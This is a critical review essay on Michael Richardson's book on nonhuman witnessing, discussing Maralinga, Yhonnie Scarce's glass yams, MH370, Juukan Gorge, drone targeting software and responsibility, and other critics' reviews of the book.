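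Parts of the chapter come from his 2018 article *Climate Trauma, or the Affects of the Catastrophe to Come*. The meeting in Tuvalu and the latest of the artworks he discusses came after the article. In the book, climate trauma means the break that occurs because no individual can come to terms with the climate crisis as a whole. Ecological trauma includes this but places the injury in the relations themselves, whether or not anyone is trying to grasp them. Richardson also disagrees with the philosopher Timothy Morton, who calls global warming a "hyperobject", a thing too spread out in time and space for people to perceive directly. Richardson argues that treating the crisis as one enormous object draws attention away from particular losses and from whoever caused them.

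### Maralinga in glass

Richardson's most detailed case for the idea is British nuclear testing in Australia. By his account, Britain exploded bombs on the Montebello Islands, off Western Australia, and at Emu Field and Maralinga in the South Australian desert. The first test was in 1952, and work at Maralinga continued until 1963. Britain set off seven atomic explosions at Maralinga, but the worst contamination came from what officials called "minor tests", which scattered and blew up plutonium to study safety and the effects of radiation.

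Yami Lester, a Yankunytjatjara man whose name Richardson prints the wrong way round, described the Emu Field tests to a Royal Commission in 1984. He remembered a bang, and later black smoke that rolled quietly through the trees. Afterwards people had sore eyes, rashes, vomiting and diarrhoea. The commission accepted that fallout had reached Aboriginal people as a black mist and may have made some of them ill for a time, but said it lacked the evidence to decide whether the mist had caused lasting illness. Nyarri Morgan, a young man at the time of the tests, thought he was seeing the spirit of his gods. Kangaroos fell to the ground, and people who took them for a gift ate them and became sick.

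In Morgan's story, the explosion turned food that seemed to come from the gods into something that made people sick, which is an example of what Richardson means by a break in relations. The authorities also moved Pitjantjatjara people from Ooldea to Yalata, more than 150 kilometres to the south, and closed the test area to its owners. For many Aboriginal people, "Country" means the land together with its animals, people, memories and law, so they lose more than property when they are shut out of it. The government formally returned Maralinga in 2009, after several clean-ups. Scientists at Monash University still found plutonium in the soil in 2021. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in such weapons, has a half-life of 24,000 years.

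Yhonnie Scarce, a Kokatha and Nukunu artist, made *Thunder Raining Poison* about these tests in 2015. Thousands of blown-glass yams, most of them clear and some black or blue, hang from the ceiling in the shape of a teardrop. From a distance they look like the cloud of a nuclear explosion. Yams are a traditional food that Aboriginal women in particular knew how to gather and manage, but the glass ones are inedible. The critic Daniel Browning, a Bundjalung and Kullilli man, compares them to torn-out organs or evidence from an exhumation.

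The choice of glass matters because the heat of the bombs also made glass, fusing the desert sand into a crust. Contractors later tried to seal the plutonium at Maralinga inside blocks of glass, but as costs grew, the government abandoned this plan and buried the waste. Richardson connects these facts to Scarce's method of shaping each yam with her own breath. He reads the work as nonhuman witnessing because it makes the damage to people, plants and land perceptible at once.

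This is a persuasive interpretation of the sculpture, but it passes over a difference between the two kinds of glass. The explosions physically produced the crust at Maralinga, which would be there even if nobody had ever studied it. Scarce, an artist from the affected peoples, made the yams decades later to say something about what happened, which is close to what Richardson elsewhere calls testimony. He acknowledges that human hands made the work. The contaminated soil therefore supports his claim that matter registers violence, whereas the sculpture shows how a person can get others to respond to that violence.

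### Radical absence

Plutonium can still be measured at Maralinga, but the last chapter turns to radical absence, the forceful presence of things that have gone. One of Richardson's main examples is Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board and lost contact with air traffic control within an hour. Military radar picked up a few traces of the plane, and a communications satellite exchanged six automatic signals with it, which engineers call handshakes.

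Investigators used the delay in the replies to estimate how far the plane was from the satellite. Radio waves travel about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so an extra thousandth of a second on the round trip would put the plane 150 kilometres farther away. But each distance matched a ring of possible positions on the map. The calculations left a possible crash zone of some 1.8 million square miles, and on 24 March Malaysia declared the plane lost in the Indian Ocean without finding any wreckage. Part of a wing washed up on Réunion Island the following year.

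The handshakes are a better example of nonhuman registering than most in the book, since they preserved something about the flight's last hours that no living person could describe. But Richardson gives more attention to the people following the search. News channels ran constant updates, and amateurs studied maps for islands where a plane might have landed. Every time people checked their phones and found no news, they encountered the absence again. Richardson says this was nothing like the families' grief, but he thinks it was still a small shock to people's trust in a world that satellites and transponders seemed to monitor completely.

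The chapter joins war, data and ecology through the networks that deliver such shocks. It opens with the video in which Islamic State killed the journalist James Foley in 2014. Richardson never watched it, but he describes the fear of coming across it in a feed, where a distant war could appear on anyone's phone. He also discusses Facebook, whose software may prompt people to get in touch with a friend who has died. The networks' data centres also use large amounts of electricity and water. These examples show that machines affect how people encounter death and loss. They give less support to the idea that machines are witnesses, because in most of these cases the absence matters to the person looking at the screen.

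An earlier version of the chapter appeared in 2018 as *Radical Absence: Encountering Traumatic Affect in Digitally Mediated Disappearance*. The book's final example applies the concept well beyond screens. On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge, in Western Australia, to extend an iron ore mine. The site was sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura peoples and held evidence that people had used it for more than 46,000 years. Burchell Hayes, one of the traditional owners, told a parliamentary inquiry that the spirits of their relatives came to rest there.

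Richardson lists a 4,000-year-old length of plaited hair and ancient bone tools among the losses, but archaeologists had removed the hair and a bone tool in 2014 during a salvage excavation. The objects that a scientist could date and a court could examine had survived, and the explosives destroyed the place itself. This fits his argument that evidence leaves out much of what a site means to its people. It also means that the owners didn't need a digital network to make the absence felt, although social media helped spread the outrage.

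Juukan Gorge is harder to reconcile with the hope that recognising more kinds of witness will change politics. The state had approved the destruction in 2013, under a heritage law that did not require its committee to consult the owners and gave them no right of appeal. Rio Tinto went ahead even though the owners had explained why the place mattered during years of consultation, and the excavation had shown how old it was. Richardson writes that the shelters were already testifying and that this had no effect until it was too late. Three executives and the chair resigned after the public outcry, but companies were still blasting other sacred sites when he wrote.

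## Whether registering an event amounts to witnessing it, and what reviewers made of the book

If the shelters at Juukan Gorge were already testifying, the question is what distinguishes them from ordinary rock. Explosives also crack rock that nobody holds sacred, and those cracks preserve a record of the blast too. If every effect that preserves something of its cause counts as witnessing, the word adds nothing to a physical description of the event. Richardson raises this difficulty himself, asking in his introduction where "mere registering" ends and witnessing begins.

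Richardson refuses to give a checklist, which he thinks would flatten the differences between cases. He also sees a paradox in using Western standards of knowledge to identify something that is supposed to exceed them. The worry about flattening is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out general criteria. Courts treat an eyewitness and a fingerprint expert differently, yet they can still say what both must do to be heard.

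In his chapter on algorithms, Richardson offers a partial criterion for when perceiving becomes witnessing. He places the two on a continuum and says that much of what people and machines perceive never becomes witnessing. A system witnesses when it makes an event matter for action. He draws on the geographer Louise Amoore, who argues that the ethical problem with algorithms lies less in how much they can see than in their power to "distill something for action". Software that labels a truck as a truck has only recognised it, but if it flags the truck to a commander as a threat, it has produced a claim that calls for a response, which may be a missile strike.

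### A land mine, a drone and a tear gas classifier

A land mine is a useful test because hardly anyone would call it a witness, even though it registers a footstep and acts on it by exploding. Richardson mentions mines only in passing, to contrast their "simple reactive relation between sensing and killing" with software that comes between the sensor and the weapon. But complexity alone can't separate witnessing from registering. An anti-tank mine already sorts events crudely, since a person's weight will not normally set it off, and a more complex fuse would not make it a witness.

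Richardson's full definition of witnessing suggests a better explanation, because it also requires an address to others and a demand that they respond. The mine addresses nobody, and its explosion is the whole response, so no one can respond differently. Agile Condor, the targeting computer that hangs under a drone's wing, sends selected images to people who can still decide what to do. Richardson calls it a "liminal" witness because it determines what is significant before anyone looks.

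This explanation implies that weapons witness less as they become more autonomous, which Richardson would probably not welcome, since he thinks that autonomous war makes nonhuman witnessing more important. If the Air Force let the same computer fire without human approval, the software would analyse the same images in the same way, but it would no longer address anybody, and so it would be closer to the mine. He could reply that the weapon's stored data would still address investigators afterwards, but so would the fragments of a mine.

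Forensic Architecture's tear gas classifier meets the criterion because it picks out frames for researchers to inspect. The phone that filmed the protest does not, because it recorded every frame alike. The classifier meets it only while somebody is waiting for the results, though. The same program running on a forgotten computer would produce identical scores and call on no one. Richardson can accept this, because he says that context helps to turn perceiving into witnessing. But the two computers would then differ only in the people around them, and under his definition witnessing does not require people.

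A smoke alarm would also meet the criterion. It registers smoke, alerts whoever is at home and calls for a response, and it does so for burnt toast as readily as for a house fire. A system can make an event matter for action even if it never happened, as when targeting software flags a farmer's truck as armed. The criterion gives no way to tell a mistaken witness from a device that has witnessed nothing.

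Richardson also doesn't apply it consistently. When he discusses the aftermath of drone strikes, he writes that the air carrying the light and force of an explosion is already witnessing the ruined flesh and scarred rock. He also finds witnessing in marks in the dirt too faint to detect. Air does not select anything or present it to anyone, and people cannot act on marks they can't detect. If these count as witnessing, registering is enough after all, and it is hard to see why the land mine should not count too.

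### Schuppli, Weizman and Fuller, and Pugliese

Several writers close to Richardson, including Susan Schuppli, Eyal Weizman and Matthew Fuller, avoid this problem by requiring more of a witness than registering an event. Richardson visited Goldsmiths in 2020 and thanks them, among others, for conversations that helped him with "some thorny questions". He also summarises their theories and says where he departs from each.

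Schuppli, an artist and researcher who has worked with Forensic Architecture, writes in *Material Witness* about objects that preserve traces of what happened to them. By Richardson's account, she holds that matter becomes a material witness only when people uncover its history, make it legible and offer it for public debate. By this standard, the plutonium at Maralinga would qualify only once scientists had measured it and presented their results to, for example, a public inquiry. Schuppli thus clearly separates registering an event from witnessing it, a distinction Richardson leaves unclear. He objects that witnessing may lead to public argument but does not depend on it.

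Because Richardson doesn't require a public forum, he can include things that leave nothing to exhibit. One Afghan slang word for drones is *bnngina*, after the noise they make. The noise vibrates the eardrum and then is gone, so Schuppli treats it as a case that strains her concept. Richardson counts hearing it as witnessing, because the sound makes people feel a possible future strike in their bodies now. This usefully widens the range of what counts as witnessing, but the listeners are human, and a villager who described the noise to a court would be a witness in the most traditional sense.

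Richardson's account gains this range but loses the place where others can object. In his interview with UNSW, he said that people should stop locating authority in the human witness "at the expense of other forms of knowing". But a human witness has authority in court partly because the other side can ask questions. Someone also has to ask whether a soil sample came from the right place and whether the instrument worked. Schuppli's condition allows for those questions, and Richardson offers no substitute.

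Weizman and Fuller are closer to Richardson's view than Schuppli is. In *Investigative Aesthetics* they use "aesthetics" to mean sensing and making sense, and Richardson reports that they find it in all kinds of entities. They are mainly interested in how investigators challenge an official story by combining what survivors, cameras and buildings have registered. But Richardson says that sensing and sense-making can produce a witnessing relation without any investigators, method or apparatus.

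The advantage is that he can discuss violence that nobody has investigated, which is probably most violence. A mine can poison a creek whether or not anyone samples the water. Yet investigators supply much of what makes his own best cases convincing. In Aleppo, for instance, nobody could have told from the Landsat pixels alone what had changed.

Joseph Pugliese's *Biopolitics of the More-Than-Human* is about war and how the law is tied to military and colonial power. He calls for a "forensic ecology" that examines what military violence leaves of animals, plants and land as well as of people. Richardson cites Pugliese's account of an attack on a village in Yemen, after which the remains of animals, children and adults were often impossible to tell apart. A list of human casualties leaves out part of what happened. Pugliese wants such mixed remains to count together as testimony to an "evidentiary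 truth".

Richardson says he is concerned with processes that never appear in legal terms. He therefore doesn't have to wait for a court to recognise a harm, which is sensible when the law permitted the harm, as it did at Juukan Gorge. But a court can name a defendant and order them to pay or stop. Without the law, witnessing in Richardson's sense still calls for a response, but nobody can make the people responsible give one.

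### Who answers for the software

The loss of legal force matters more because Richardson calls some software both a witness and a perpetrator. If a crew fires on a family after a program has flagged their car, a general might readily agree that the program was the perpetrator, because that would shift blame away from the military.

Richardson does not intend to give the general this excuse. He wants to move people from the centre of the analysis without "doing away with human responsibility" for the systems they build. He thinks it would take "anthropomorphic gymnastics" to credit an algorithm with morality, and he says that recognising a machine's agency doesn't mean making it a citizen. In his view, then, the program takes part in the killing but cannot be blamed for it.

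Richardson is less convincing about who can be held responsible. He writes that the drone system spreads decisions so widely that no one is "singularly responsible" for a given strike, and concludes that nonhuman witnessing cannot be translated into individual responsibility. But several people can each be responsible for part of the same harm. The investigators of the Uruzgan strike criticised the drone's operators for some failures and a headquarters for others. International law also holds commanders responsible for some crimes they should have stopped their subordinates from committing. Spreading a decision across a network makes blame harder to assign, which is a reason to keep better records of who decided what.

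The usual remedy is to keep a person "in the loop" to approve each attack. A person "on the loop" supervises and can step in, while a weapon with people "off the loop" runs without direct oversight. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, has proposed finer grades of human control. Richardson thinks these distinctions help the campaign to ban such weapons, but he doubts that the person in the loop judges as independently as the phrase suggests, because that person sees what the software has selected, and the software has learned from what earlier people did. Following Amoore, he argues that neither the person nor the machine can fully account for the decision.

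Richardson is right that an officer who approves a screenful of suggested targets may add very little protection. But people can be responsible for something without complete self-knowledge. A driver who can't explain how he failed to see a cyclist still has to answer for hitting her. The officer could have asked how often the software was wrong, and whoever deployed it could have insisted on an answer first. Richardson's approach may help by directing attention to people involved earlier, such as those who chose the training pictures, but an investigator who called the software a tool rather than a witness could find them just as well.

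### The politics of the coda

In an eleven-page coda, Richardson sets out what he hopes nonhuman witnessing will lead to. He begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, which he takes as proof of how deeply people depend on one another and on nonhuman life. The pandemic also exposed how unequally governments treat people. In Sydney, armed police and soldiers patrolled the diverse working-class suburbs of the south-west while the wealthy east and north went largely undisturbed. He concludes that existing politics cannot handle this interdependence or planetary crises.

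Richardson's alternative starts from communication. He follows the media theorist Sean Cubitt, who argues that our environments communicate constantly and that politics has to include them. He also takes from the philosopher Jacques Rancière the idea that politics happens when those who have no part in the existing order demand one. Richardson combines the two, counting rivers and animals among the dispossessed, along with people whom others have treated as less than human. He says that uranium isotopes at Maralinga go on communicating with the plants, sand and people there. "Communicating" seems to mean little more than "affecting" here, which again raises the question of whether registering an event amounts to witnessing it.

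The most useful idea in the coda is opacity, taken from the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant. Thinking about the Atlantic slave trade and those who drowned in it, Glissant defended a right not to be transparent to others. An Aboriginal community might refuse to tell a mining company a restricted story about a place and still expect the company to leave it alone. At Juukan Gorge, years of explaining did not save the site. A politics that respected opacity would not make a place's protection depend on how well its owners explain it.

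It is harder to see what opacity means for machines. Richardson treats opacity as a condition of all existence, and armies already keep their targeting software opaque by classifying it. He describes his politics as one for the dispossessed, so he presumably would not offer a weapons contractor the same right to withhold things. He also says people will have to ask whether armed drones should continue to exist among the many worlds he wants to protect, but he doesn't say how they should decide.

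This vagueness is partly deliberate. Richardson rules out a "parliament of things" and offers no blueprint or policy guidance, because he thinks fixing a form now would shut out futures that nobody can yet imagine. He also admits that resolving conflicts between worlds, where the outcome might be lethal, is an immense challenge that he can only point to. But politics exists mostly to settle such conflicts. If a dam would light a town and drown a wetland, Richardson would have the townspeople attend to the wetland as something that addresses them. He gives no procedure for deciding between the two, and no response if the townspeople attend carefully and still build the dam.

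He also calls legal rights for nature worthy but unable to change the conditions of politics. His own example of the Whanganui River in New Zealand suggests that he dismisses them too quickly. Richardson writes that the state recognised the river as sentient after more than a century of Māori struggle, but the Act passed in 2017 actually made it a legal person. The Act describes the river as an indivisible and living whole, in keeping with how the Māori of the river understand it, and creates an office of two people to act on its behalf, one nominated by the Crown and the other by the tribes with interests in the river. This doesn't settle every dispute about the river, but it makes clear who speaks for it, which Richardson's coda doesn't do for the wetland.

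### Reviews and later use

Delia Byrnes comes closest to pressing these difficulties in *Review of Michael Richardson’s Nonhuman Witnessing*, published in ASAP/J. She admires the book's range of material, singles out the pages on nuclear testing and Yhonnie Scarce as some of the freshest, and credits Richardson with showing that activists can use the same kinds of technology as armies. She then asks where witnessing of any kind can "stake its claim" when disinformation is eroding trust in science, courts and the news.

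It is a good question, because science, courts and the media expect a witness to be human and its testimony to be verifiable, and Richardson rejects both requirements together. One could easily drop the first and keep the second, as Forensic Architecture does when it checks what its classifier finds. Byrnes doesn't press the point. She notes that Richardson says nonhuman witnessing is no panacea, and she ends by treating its ambiguity as a source of political possibility. This is rather generous, since a government that wants to deny a strike can use that ambiguity just as well.

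Declan Fry's review, *Inside meatspace* (Australian Book Review, 2024), is more an essay prompted by the book than an assessment of it. Fry opens with an experimental film about a body and a machine, suggests that our senses may themselves be algorithms, and moves on to Google searches, pornography and deepfakes. Fry is gloomier than Byrnes about trust, writing that "mediation no longer commands trust" and asking how film, photography and journalism can continue without it. Fry also reads Scarce's glass as a material rendering of the atomic blasts, not merely a representation of them. This supports Richardson's interpretation of the sculpture, but Fry does not examine Richardson's argument for it or give an overall verdict on the book.

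Four more academic reviews appear as short extracts on the Duke University Press page for Richardson's book. Richard Carter-White, in *Social and Cultural Geography*, calls it "ingeniously structured and beautifully written" and finds its account of witnessing original. Janica Ezzeldien, in the *LSE Review of Books*, praises the varied case studies and recommends the book to students and practitioners as well as scholars. Richard A. Carter, in *Continuum*, values the vocabulary it gives readers for connecting technology, the environment and war. Mark Filipowich, in *Visual Studies*, calls it "theoretically adventurous" and describes its questions as increasingly important "if not new". Publishers choose such extracts to sell books, so readers can't tell from them whether the reviewers also had objections.

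The same page carries endorsements, which deserve less weight than reviews. One is from Weizman, whose work the book discusses at length, and another is from the political theorist Jairus Grove, whose account of war Richardson relies on. The page also lists under "Praise" a paragraph from the University of New South Wales, Richardson's employer, that matches the wording of the university's news story about him.

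Emma Minkley has since extended the concept in *The Space Between Shadows and Quiet* (2025), a review essay for the South African history journal *Kronos*. She reads Richardson alongside Amber Jamilla Musser and Tina Campt, who both write about race and the senses. Campt studies photographs that colonial institutions and collectors used to classify Black people, including portraits of women at a mission near Durban in 1894. The women look still, but Campt finds a muscular tension in their poses that she interprets as a kind of refusal. She calls her method "listening to images" because it depends on feeling something in the picture that is not straightforwardly visible.

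Minkley connects this with Richardson's discussion of the sound of drones, and suggests that such looking is itself "nonhuman", or perhaps more than human, because it does not rely mainly on the eyes. The essay adopts Richardson's idea, but whereas his nonhuman witness is typically something like a sensor or a stretch of damaged ground, Minkley's can be a person looking at a photograph in the right way. This fits Richardson's view that all witnessing is partly nonhuman, but a concept that covers both a targeting computer and an attentive visitor to an archive no longer distinguishes much.
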